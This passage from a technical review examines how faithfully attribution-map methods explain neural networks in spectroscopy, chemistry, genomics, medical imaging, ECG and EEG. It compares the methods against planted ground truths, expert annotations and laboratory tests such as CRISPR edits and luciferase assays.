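The same difficulty affects tests on spectra. A Raman spectrum records how strongly a sample scatters light at each of many wavenumbers, and its peaks indicate which molecules are present. In *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026) mixed recorded spectra of pure biochemicals on a computer and created four classes with zero, one, two or three added peaks at different places. A small convolutional network distinguished the classes with 99.9% accuracy.

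The team compared Grad-CAM and gradient SHAP with its own method, Spec-ReX, which divides a spectrum into intervals and masks them in various combinations. An interval that preserves the prediction by itself gets a score of 1, and one that preserves it only together with k others gets 1/(k + 1). The method then subdivides the intervals that matter and repeats the process. To mask an interval, it replaces the recorded values with a smooth curve joining the two ends, or with a simpler substitute such as the spectrum's minimum.

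| Method | Overlap with the planted peaks (1 is perfect) | Share of the map's total score on the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-ReX, smooth curve | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Spec-ReX, minimum value | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gradient SHAP, best version | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Spec-ReX did best, but only 56% of its total score lay on the peaks, and its overlap was hardly better than SHAP's. The choice of substitute mattered as much as the choice of method, since using the minimum value cut the share on the peaks to 9%. The minimum-value version still came first on an insertion test, which needs no correct map, so a researcher without the correct answer would probably have picked the wrong version.

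Blake and colleagues treat everything SHAP highlighted away from the peaks as noise, arguing that no region counts against a class in this problem. That seems too strict, because a peak that marks one class is evidence against the other three, and a network could reasonably use that peak's absence when predicting one of them.

The ranking also changed as the spectra became more realistic. When the classes differed by the presence of DNA, which has many peaks, SHAP hit 31% of the known DNA peaks and Spec-ReX 24%. In real mixtures prepared in the laboratory, Grad-CAM hit 34%, Spec-ReX 2% and SHAP none. These figures are weak evidence of which method is most faithful, because peaks can shift when a sample dries and the network could have learned to use any subset of them.

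### Planted substructures

Chemists can construct such tests from real molecules, because a computer can label a molecule by any rule about its structure. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues trained networks to detect a benzene ring, or a combination such as a fluoride and a carbonyl group in the same molecule. These graph neural networks treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and update each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. For each combination, the dataset had equal numbers of molecules with both groups, either one alone, and neither, so a network could not succeed by finding only one group.

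The team tried 195 configurations for each combination of task and network type, and kept the most accurate tenth, all of which scored above 95%. The correct map highlights the atoms in the groups named by the rule. Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) came closest to it. CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, works only on networks whose last step sums one value per atom, and it reports each atom's contribution to that sum. All the methods tended to do best on the simplest type of network.

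One additive task used Crippen's model, which estimates a molecule's preference for oil-like octanol over water (its logP) by adding up a fixed number for each atom based on its type. Those numbers are therefore the correct scores. Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen, in *Crippen's logP as a quantitative molecular benchmark for explainable AI heatmaps*, also recommend this test, especially if researchers can adjust the correct scores to the way the model being explained represents molecules.

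Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also added a shortcut to the training data. The label depended on one substructure, but a second one appeared with it increasingly often. As the pairing became more common, the networks came to respond to the two together, so a faithful map should have highlighted both. CAM and Integrated Gradients followed this change most closely. This result is more encouraging than the watermark experiment, although the researchers again knew which substructure to look for. They also found that the maps became less accurate late in training even when the predictions got no worse, so a good test score does not guarantee an accurate map.

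All these comparisons use molecules that contain the pattern. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, also tested maps of molecules that lack it. They took 50,000 real drug-like molecules and set seven tasks, from detecting a boron atom to counting rings. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom in it matters more than another to the boron task, so they counted a map as correct if none of its scores stood out from the rest.

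| Method | Ranking of the right atoms when the pattern is present (0.5 is chance) | Share of maps with no outliers when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Integrated Gradients highlighted some atoms in about six of every ten maps of molecules that lacked the pattern. Most methods that were good at locating a pattern were bad at showing its absence. Proszewska and colleagues assume that a network with nearly perfect predictions reasons as a chemist would. But the network might give weight to fragments that resemble the pattern before ruling them out, in which case some of the outliers would accurately reflect its computation. Either way, a highlighted fragment may not be part of a pattern, and a chemist usually doesn't know whether one is present.

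### How far the answers carry over

Every test so far compares an attribution map of the network with the known answer to the problem, assuming that the network has learned the problem as designed. The sea-temperature results suggest that even a network with an R² of 99% did not learn it exactly. If the network had been identical to F, Integrated Gradients and occlusion would have returned Cᵢ(xᵢ) exactly, and the correlation would have been 1. Most of the gap between 0.8 and 1 must therefore come from differences between the network and F.

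When features are correlated, networks can learn different functions and still predict equally accurately. If two neighbouring grid points always have the same anomaly, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ make identical predictions, but the first depends on one point and the second on both. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several networks on each of a series of versions of the sea-temperature problem with increasingly strong correlations. The networks predicted almost equally well, but with strong correlations their attribution maps varied much more and could depart far from the correct one. The evidence suggested that the networks had learned different functions, rather than that the attribution methods had failed.

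Treating a block of neighbouring grid points as one feature made the maps agree much better, as the theory on correlated features predicts. For real problems, where no correct map exists, Krell and colleagues propose training several networks and checking whether their maps agree. If they don't, a map from one of them may still help to debug that network, but it is poor evidence about the ocean. Grouping also has a risk, because explanations at different scales can describe a network's behaviour in opposite ways, as Krell and colleagues found in earlier work on a network that forecasts coastal fog.

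Another response is to derive the correct explanation from the network's behaviour instead of from the problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, and tests explanations against the second. It builds on a dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Because the images are synthetic, a researcher can remove the wings without leaving a hole, and the drop in the network's output is by definition the wings' importance. The paper extends the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in the nine methods it tested. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the mismatch between data and model by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted models, whose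 behaviour is known without training. However, a handcrafted model may have little in common with a trained one.

Removing parts tests only one definition of importance. By that definition, the correct importance of each of the gene's two interchangeable binding sites would be zero, and Integrated Gradients would be penalized for assigning each 0.5. Additive problems avoid this conflict because occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the same results on them when the baseline is zero. These problems therefore cannot show which method to trust when features interact, as binding sites, atoms and weather systems commonly do.

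## Maps compared with expert annotations and measured binding sites

The correct attribution map for real data is unknown, but specialists or laboratory assays can often identify the parts of the input that should matter. For example, radiologists outline lesions on X-rays, and assays locate the sites where a protein binds DNA. Comparing a map with these regions tests the map and the model together.

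### An audit of five DNA-binding proteins

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, made this comparison on a large scale. They further trained three existing DNA models with different architectures (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, or NTv3) to predict whether a given protein binds a stretch of DNA. Positive examples were centred on a peak in laboratory binding data, and negatives came from regions without a peak, matched to the positives by chromosome and length. The dataset included about 289,000 training and 11,500 test sequences. UniBind, a database of binding sites, supplied the site's position in over 88,000 sequences across the whole dataset.

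The team chose five proteins to test the maps in different ways. It expected CTCF and MAX to be easy because they have strong motifs. GATA1 binds a short, variable motif of about six bases, which tests how precisely a map can locate a site. SP1 tends to bind regions rich in G and C, and TBP regions rich in A and T, so a model could do well on either by learning the overall mix of letters. The five attribution methods were DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how much a change at one position alters the model's predictions at the others.

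The methods often disagreed about the same prediction. When Zhou and colleagues ranked all positions by absolute score, the mean rank correlation between methods was below 0.4 for every pair. It was highest for mutagenesis and LIME (0.373) and slightly negative for Integrated Gradients and the categorical Jacobian (−0.021). They also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions, using

overlap = positions on both lists / positions on either list.

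DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had the highest mean overlap, 0.494, which means they typically agreed on about 13 of the 20 most important positions. The overlap is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on either list. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions, and 13/27 is 0.48. Zhou and colleagues interpret the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which understates the agreement. The rank correlations may also understate it, because they include the many positions that hardly matter, whose order is largely noise.

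To test whether the maps highlighted the known sites, the team took the window of the same length as the annotated site with the highest total score and measured how much of the site it covered, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The results below are for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Model accuracy | Sequences with an annotated site (negatives included) | Median recovery of the site |
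|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95% | 41% | Above 0.5 for all methods |
| GATA1 | 94% | 35% | 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| MAX | 89% | 26% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 87% | 11% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 85% | 5% | Near 0 |

A window placed at random in a long sequence would usually miss the site completely, so the medians for MAX and GATA1 are poor but probably better than chance. Placing the window at the centre of every sequence would be a stricter control, because binding sites tend to lie close to the peak of the signal. MAX may also have been a harder case than the team intended, because the core of its motif, CACGTG, is no longer than GATA1's.

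The deletion tests gave similar results. For CTCF, NTv3's output fell fastest when the masked positions came from mutagenesis, followed by LIME and Integrated Gradients, and slowest when they came from DeepLIFT or the categorical Jacobian. Across the five proteins, Integrated Gradients performed best most often, but its results varied widely between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the average output stayed close to 1 during deletion for every method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found the features behind those predictions.

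The network may not have relied on a small set of features. Because the team did not match the negatives for base composition, a network could recognise many SP1 regions from their high proportion of G and C. Masking a few dozen positions would change little, because that evidence is spread over the whole sequence, and even a perfect map would do badly on both the deletion test and the recovery test. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* supports this explanation, since it reports that networks gave random DNA high scores for the same two proteins. Zhou and colleagues also suspect base composition, but they describe it as confounding the explanations, whereas the fault lies in the training data if the network really does respond to composition.

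### Three readings of a mismatch

When a map misses an annotated site, the map may not reflect what the model uses, the model may rely on other parts of the sequence, or the annotation may be incomplete. The recovery scores are consistent with all three explanations. Recovery is worst for SP1 and TBP, for which the model is least accurate, the fewest sequences have an annotated site, and deletion suggests that the maps are least faithful. The recovery test excludes sequences with no annotated site, but a sequence with one can also contain a second, unrecorded site. A map that highlights the unrecorded site instead scores 0, even though the site is real.

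A researcher can begin to distinguish these interpretations by editing the input. In one edit, the researcher destroys the annotated site, for instance by shuffling its bases, and in another, the stretch the map highlights.

| Output when the annotated site is gone | Output when the highlighted stretch is gone | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The map misreports the model |
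| Stays the same | Falls | The model uses something else, or a real site missing from the annotation |
| Falls | Falls | The model uses both, and the map found only one |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The evidence is spread out, or several sites can replace one another |

The case in the last row needs a further test, such as destroying several sites at once. To check whether the model relied on base composition, the researcher can retrain it with negatives that have the same base composition as the positives. If the same attribution method then finds more of the sites, the earlier misses were probably due to the original model.

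Determining whether the annotation is incomplete requires new biological evidence, such as changing the highlighted bases in living cells and measuring whether the protein still binds. Editing the model's input is not enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing the sites for such experiments at random from the whole range of scores, including known sites that the map scored low, and registering the choice in advance. Testing only the most striking highlights can confirm some of them but cannot show how many real sites the map missed.

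### Radiologists' outlines

Annotations of medical images are human judgements and therefore uncertain. Saporta and colleagues accounted for this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) by measuring how well other radiologists matched the reference outlines. They compared seven attribution methods with this human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists.

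Vague annotation cannot explain the whole gap, because the radiologists faced the same uncertain outlines. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. This is expected, since the method enlarges a coarse grid, and it suggests that the map caused part of the gap. But Grad-CAM also located abnormalities better when the model was more confident, so some of the misses may reflect what the model had failed to learn. The benchmark cannot separate these causes. A network can also use signs outside the outline, as DeGrave's COVID-19 networks did with the letters on the X-rays.

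More recent results for breast imaging are no better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, reports a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring point falls inside the marked lesion. Five of the 14 studies evaluated their explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and just two tested them on external data.

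### Molecules that differ by one small group

Chemists can derive annotations from measured potency by using activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different potency against the same protein. If the two molecules share a core and differ only in a small group of atoms attached to it, that group presumably explains the difference in potency. Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp (2022), in *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs*, used such pairs to test attribution maps. Their benchmark covers 723 proteins, and the two molecules in each pair differ at least tenfold in potency.

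*Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) describes two ways to score the maps. One takes a pair of molecules, labels the atoms that differ between them positive in the more potent molecule and negative in the other, and counts how many of these atoms have the right sign in the map. The same atoms can get contradictory labels in different pairs. If molecules A, B and C differ only at one place and have potencies of 8, 7 and 9 on a logarithmic scale, A's atoms there are labelled positive when A is paired with B and negative when it is paired with C, although A's map is the same in both cases.

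The other score, called global direction, avoids this problem by comparing the two maps. It counts a pair as correct if

sign(a₁ − a₂) = sign(y₁ − y₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average scores of the differing atoms in each molecule, and y₁ and y₂ are the measured potencies. It tests only which molecule's group gets the higher score, and coin tosses would be right half the time.

Jiménez-Luna and colleagues found that maps of older kinds of model tended to do better than those of graph neural networks. They also reported in their 2021 preprint that no method worked well or consistently enough on unseen molecules. Amara and colleagues later tested 350 of the proteins. They tried to improve the graph networks by adding a training penalty that made the differing atoms account for the difference in potency. With class activation mapping, the penalty improved global direction for 66% of the proteins,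 but the average prediction error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 logarithmic units. The best approach was still a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, combined with a form of occlusion that masks one atom at a time.

The networks themselves may explain much of this gap. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphCliff* that standard graph networks represent the two molecules of a cliff almost identically. If a network predicts nearly the same potency for both, a faithful map will show little difference between them, and it will score poorly on the benchmark because of the model's error. A fairer test of the methods would include only pairs for which the model correctly predicts the difference in potency.

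In *ACES-GNN*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw the same crowding of representations in data on 30 protein targets. They trained graph networks both to predict potency and to produce Grad-CAM maps with the right direction on activity cliffs. On test molecules, global direction improved for 28 of the 30 targets, significantly for 18. Targets with larger gains in explanation tended to have larger gains in predicting cliffs (a correlation of 0.56), which again suggests that the poor maps came partly from the networks themselves. Masking atoms in a random forest still gave better maps on average. Because the networks were trained to produce maps that pass this kind of test, passing it is weaker evidence that the maps describe the networks faithfully.

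The annotation can be wrong as well. Chen, Yu and colleagues warn that the differing atoms are only a proxy for the true cause of an activity cliff, which may take detailed biophysical work to find. For example, a new group could push the shared core out of its usual position in the protein. A map that highlighted the core would be partly right but would get no credit for it.

The random forest's advantage also depends on the test used. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* (2026) tested three models on 298 activity cliffs among antibiotics. Differences in the scores for the drugs' cores could explain 92% of the cliffs for a random forest and 69% for a graph network. A second test checked whether some other part of the molecule had a negative score that could explain the loss of activity. On that test the two models were almost equal, at 81% for the random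 forest and 79% for the graph network.

### Does a more accurate model give better maps?

If inaccurate models cause many of the mismatches, maps should improve as models become more accurate. Khasanova and Tetko (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, starting with a task whose answer they knew. They trained a network to detect functional groups, the small groups of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts, and it made no errors on test molecules. Integrated Gradients, gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and occlusion gave closely matching maps that highlighted the right atoms, while Grad-CAM gave more diffuse maps.

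The same type of network then learned to predict whether a compound causes mutations, with an AUROC of 0.85. In the paper's examples, the maps highlighted structures known to cause mutations, such as a three-membered epoxide ring. Using both tasks helps to identify why a method's maps fail to match the known structures. A method that fails on the functional groups is a poor choice for that network. If it succeeds there but fails on mutations, the likely problem is what the network learned or the list of known structures.

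Khasanova and Tetko next made the network less accurate by randomly flipping 5% to 50% of the training labels. Agreement between explanation methods weakened gradually, then fell sharply once performance dropped to about 0.65. They conclude that the disagreements others have reported come more from unreliable models than from the explanation methods.

Their own results limit that conclusion. Integrated Gradients, gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT agreed closely at every level of label noise, including 50%, where the labels carry no information about mutations. These three methods perform similar calculations, so they can agree no matter how little the network has learned. The loss of agreement came from pairs that included occlusion or Grad-CAM.

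High accuracy does not guarantee agreement either. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) studied 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from 192,257 patients at a Dutch hospital. Each input was a single representative beat, computed from a ten-second recording. For each of nine diagnostic classes, they trained ten convolutional networks from different random starting weights. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every class. They then used 12 methods to compute more than 1.5 million maps for test recordings from 250 patients. The study compares the maps with one another and with the networks' behaviour, but it has no expert annotations.

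| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Different methods, same network | Correlations of 0.34 to 0.96 among methods that use a baseline; low between families of methods |
| Same method, ten networks | Mean correlation 0.52, from 0.29 (guided Grad-CAM) to 0.82 (SmoothGrad) |
| Randomising the weights of one network | Most correlations with the original map fell to near 0, but not those of the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation |
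| Disturbing the 30% of points with the highest scores | AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for the gradient, input times gradient and Deep SHAP, 0.75 for most others and 0.92 for Grad-CAM |

Arends and colleagues acknowledge that the low correlations between families of methods are expected from how the families are defined. The variation between networks is more troubling for a scientist who wants to discover which part of a heartbeat reveals a disease. With a typical method, retraining the network on the same data would give a noticeably different map. Arends and colleagues count this against the methods, citing the principle that two networks with identical behaviour should get identical maps. But networks with similar accuracy can respond differently to individual recordings, as Krell and colleagues found for sea temperatures. One way to test whether the networks or the maps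 are at fault would be to alter the same segment of the ECG given to all ten networks. If their outputs changed in the same way while their maps differed, the maps would be the problem.

The ranking of methods also reverses Bommer and colleagues' ranking for climate maps, where SmoothGrad did well when they disturbed the weights and badly when they deleted grid points. This is probably partly because Arends and colleagues disturbed the ECG by replacing each point with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus random noise. Neighbouring points in an ECG are usually similar, so the test mainly measures how the network responds to noise. That favours sensitivity methods such as the gradient and SmoothGrad.

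With single-beat input, an expert's annotation could mislead even when the expert is right about the disease. Doctors diagnose sinus bradycardia from a slow heart rate, which they read from the spacing between beats. One averaged beat shows the rate only indirectly, so the network must rely largely on other signs, such as the timing of waves within the beat. A map that highlighted those signs would not match the doctors' usual criterion, but it could still be correct about the network.

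Even a map that matches an annotation exactly may not show which feature the network used. Arends and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights the T wave, the part of the beat in which the heart's main chambers recover electrically. The network might be responding to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which ends where the T wave does. A cardiologist would measure each of these differently, and the map does not show which one to measure.

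## Case reports of shortcuts exposed and discoveries confirmed

An attribution map that highlights the T wave doesn't show a cardiologist which of the wave's features to measure. Some teams have learned more by following up a map with a separate test, such as an edited image, a laboratory measurement or a mathematical proof. They were looking either for faults in a model or for new knowledge.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

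In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained this accuracy. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so any systematic difference between the sources distinguished positive from negative images, even if it was irrelevant to the disease. The team recreated such a dataset with 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital.

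DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. A shortcut could explain the loss, but so could a difference in how visible the disease was. The training images taken from published figures probably showed unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish hospitals that supplied the outside images had labelled patients by laboratory test, and some of those patients may have had no visible signs. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease. The loss remained after this change, and also when they replaced the network with simpler models.

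Attribution maps gave the team an idea of what the shortcuts were. Besides the lungs and the letters marking left and right, the maps highlighted arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in the last three places, and high scores there suggested that patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

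A map can highlight a conspicuous letter regardless of what the network has learned, so the team tested the networks by editing the images. Swapping the letters between images confirmed that the networks relied on them. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which supported the suspicion about positioning.

The team also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but also added or removed letters and altered the image borders. These changes are good evidence of what a classifier could have learned from the data, but weaker evidence of what the classifiers did learn. Although the classifiers assigned the altered images to the other class, so many features had changed at once that the test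 cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of the lungs.

Testing on outside data would not have caught every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the American and the Spanish data, and the difference in positioning also appeared in both. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues plausibly conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on sex or positioning.

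A later comparison across hospitals, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, found high scores in the lower lungs and on monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. It says only that these "possibly" represent shortcuts. That caution is justified because wires and tubes stand out in an X-ray and could attract high scores in any network. Patients with breathing tubes also tend to be sicker, so a tube would be a different kind of shortcut from a letter that varies between hospitals.

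### Brain signals and an arrow on the screen

A brain-computer interface can let someone steer a wheelchair by imagining a hand movement. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and a classifier predicts from the recording whether the person is imagining moving the left or right hand. In training sessions, an arrow on a screen shows which hand to imagine moving. Imagining a movement weakens certain rhythms over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head, and the classifier is supposed to detect this weakening.

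Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, asked whether networks detect the brain's response to the arrow instead. They used recordings from 85 people in one dataset and 54 in another to test the convolutional network DeepConvNet and REVE, a much larger network pretrained on over 6,000 hours of EEG. They trained each network once on a window that began when the arrow appeared, and once on a window of the same length that began half a second later.

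In the larger dataset, the maps for the first window concentrated on the first half second and on electrodes towards the back of the head. Two of DeepConvNet's 27 electrodes, P3 and P4, received 30% of the total score. The score peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared, a peak far too early and too brief to reflect sustained imagination. With the later window, the scores spread over the whole trial, and the highest-scoring electrodes were C3 and C4, which lie over the motor cortex.

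The separate tests first measured accuracy. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the window included the arrow's appearance. The last two rows are for an older method, which averages signal strength between 8 and 30 cycles per second over the whole window.

| Model | Dataset of 85 people | Dataset of 54 people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE | +8.9 | +5.3 |
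| Older method, trained on other people | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Older method, trained on the same person | −0.1 | −2.6 |

The older method does not record timing and filters out slow waves, so it could hardly use a brief response to an arrow. It gained nothing, which fits the shortcut explanation, but it also differs from the networks in other ways.

In a more direct test without a classifier, Trocellier and colleagues averaged the raw recordings separately for left and right arrows. In the larger dataset, the two averages differed clearly about 0.2 seconds after the arrow appeared, and the difference was larger among the people whose accuracy had depended most on including the arrow. In the smaller dataset, the difference was weaker and came at about 0.1 seconds, perhaps because the arrows there did not differ in position on the screen.

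Removing the electrodes with high scores did not eliminate the shortcut; only moving the window did. After the team dropped P3, P4 and the electrode between them from the larger dataset and retrained DeepConvNet, including the arrow still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.3%. Electrical activity spreads through the head, so the remaining electrodes also picked up the response. The map may well have been right about which electrodes the first network used, but it could not show that others would serve as substitutes.

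The scores in REVE's maps also peaked about once a second with all three attribution methods the team tried. This rhythm probably came from the network's design, since REVE cuts its input into one-second pieces, but a neuroscientist could have mistaken it for brain activity.

### From scores on bases to motifs

Genomics has the most systematic route from an attribution map to a laboratory test. Biologists use this route to learn which motifs a given protein binds to, or which open up the DNA so proteins can reach it.

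It starts with a network that predicts a measurement at every base. One such measurement is ChIP-nexus. Researchers isolate pieces of DNA with a protein attached, and an enzyme trims each piece back to the protein's edge, so sequencing shows where the protein sat to within a few bases. The standard network for such data is BPNet, which Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. From a stretch of about 1,000 bases, it predicts the total number of sequencing reads, n̂, and the probability pᵢ that a read falls at position i. If the measured total is n, with kᵢ reads at position i, training minimises

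−Σ kᵢ log pᵢ + λ (log n − log n̂)²,

leaving out terms that don't depend on the network. The first part penalises a wrong shape, the second penalises a wrong total, and λ sets the balance between them.

DeepLIFT gives each base a contribution score, usually using shuffled copies of the same sequence as the baseline. TF-MoDISco then groups similar high-scoring stretches, aligns those in each group, and averages them into a motif. Each motif has two versions, one showing how often each base occurs at each position and the other showing how much it contributes on average.

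Suppose a group of four stretches of DNA has the bases G, G, G and A at one position, with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. G has a frequency of 0.75 and an average contribution of (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.375, while A has a frequency of 0.25 and an average contribution of 0.1/4 = 0.025. At the next position, all four have a T with a score of 0, so T has a frequency of 1 and an average contribution of 0. A conventional frequency table would make that T look essential, even though it contributes nothing to the prediction.

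With the motifs in hand, the researcher searches the genome for places where they contribute, and then experiments on the network. Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, use two scores for this:

isolation score = average of [log f(random DNA with the motif) − log f(random DNA)]

context score = log f(genomic DNA) − log f(genomic DNA with the motif mutated)

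The gene with two binding sites shows why each site should be tested both in isolation and in the intact gene. Suppose activity is measured directly, not as a logarithm. If either site can switch the gene on, a site adds 1 in isolation, but removing it from the intact gene lowers activity by 0. If the gene needs both sites, a site adds 0 in isolation, and removing it lowers activity by 1. Integrated Gradients gives each site 0.5 in both cases. Comparing the two tests therefore shows whether the network needs one site or both, which the attribution map leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the real gene works the same way.

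The last step is to change the DNA itself. Researchers can edit a few bases in living cells with CRISPR and repeat the measurement. They can also insert a copy of a stretch of DNA next to the gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light, and measure how brightly the cells glow.

In the first BPNet study, the network learned from the binding of four proteins in mouse embryonic stem cells. It predicted that one of these proteins, Nanog, binds preferentially to sites spaced about one turn of the DNA helix apart. It also predicted that some proteins strengthen the binding of others more than their own binding is strengthened in return. CRISPR edits supported the second prediction. Destroying a site for the protein Sox2 weakened nearby Nanog binding much more than destroying a Nanog site weakened Sox2 binding.

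### Removing the enzyme from the picture

Pampari and colleagues adapted BPNet to predict where DNA is open. Their method for removing the influence of the enzyme Tn5 shows that researchers can also use an attribution map to check a correction. They trained a small network on closed DNA so that it would learn only the enzyme's preferences, and then subtracted its predictions. If the training data had included weakly open regions, however, the network would also have learned some real motifs, and the subtraction would have removed biological signal along with the enzyme's influence.

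Pampari and colleagues therefore ran DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on the small network and set its training threshold so that the output contained no known protein motifs. At one site where the protein CTCF binds, the main network's map highlighted the CTCF motif and many stray bases. The small network's map highlighted many of the same stray bases but gave the motif no detectable score. Across open regions, the small network predicted the spread of the insertions well but did not predict their total number (a correlation of −0.16). The earlier maps likewise showed Tn5's pattern for the spread but not for the total.

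Attribution maps for an assay that used a different enzyme, DNase-I, contained one motif that matched DNase-I's own preference. That motif was less common and less influential than Tn5's. Because the pattern changed with the enzyme while the cells stayed the same, it is unlikely to reflect the cells' biology.

### Edits in living cells

*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (Dalal, McAnany and colleagues, 2025) applied BPNet to a signalling pathway that helps determine whether cells in an early mouse embryo form the placenta. The pathway acts through the protein YAP1, which attaches to DNA indirectly, by binding to another protein, TEAD4. The team measured the binding of five proteins in mouse trophoblast stem cells and trained BPNet on 187,775 regions.

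TF-MoDISco recovered the proteins' known motifs and found two unexpected ones, each a pair of sites a fixed distance apart. One is a double motif for TEAD4, and the ChIP-nexus data showed sharp TEAD4 footprints on it. Those footprints come from the same data that trained the network, so they confirm that the method summarised the data correctly but are not independent evidence.

For an independent test, the team took a 200-base stretch of DNA near the gene *Bmp7* that contains a single TEAD4 motif and a motif for TFAP2C, a protein important in placental cells. In each motif, they changed the two bases with the highest contributions. Changing either motif alone strongly reduced the light in the luciferase test, and changing both almost eliminated it. The activity with both motifs intact exceeded the sum of their separate effects, so the two proteins act synergistically.

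Both motifs were already known, and a biologist could have decided to mutate them without a network. The network added a genome-wide prediction about which partners matter. It predicted that TFAP2C helps YAP1 bind and that CDX2 and GATA3 do not, although all three are important in these cells, and that this effect weakens as the distance between the binding sites increases.

Many functional binding sites match a protein's preferred motif poorly, and the genome is full of equally poor matches that do nothing. To tell them apart, Weilert and colleagues trained a network on open DNA in mouse embryonic stem cells and used its contribution scores to pick out the sites that matter. They then checked these sites against protein-binding data that the network had not been trained on. The sites showed sharp binding footprints, even where the motif match was poor. Conventional scanning, which scores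 only the match, did much worse. Among the sites found only by scanning, even the 5,000 best matches showed almost no specific binding.

This is a stronger check than a comparison with a list of motifs, because it uses new measurements at thousands of individual sites. The network also did not learn a motif for Nanog. Earlier experiments by other researchers support this result, since removing the Nanog protein from cells changed the openness of the DNA relatively little.

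The CRISPR test targeted a site in the gene *Btbd11* with five mismatches in its 15 bases. The network predicted that changing two bases would abolish the site's effect. In the edited cells, the DNA around the site became significantly less open, although the result differed slightly from the prediction. To explain how such a weak site can matter, Weilert and colleagues compared the effects of sites of this type in random DNA and in their natural surroundings. Strong sites had about 35% more effect in their natural surroundings, while for weak sites the increase was about threefold. Most of the increase came from cooperation with neighbouring motifs.

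### Hundreds of motifs at once

The same pipeline is now used on a scale that no laboratory could match with individual edits. JASPAR, an open database of binding motifs that biologists have used since 2004, added a deep-learning collection in its latest release. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,259 BPNet models, each trained on one binding experiment on human cells. Researchers used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to extract 353 motifs for 240 proteins from these models, with one to seven motifs per protein.

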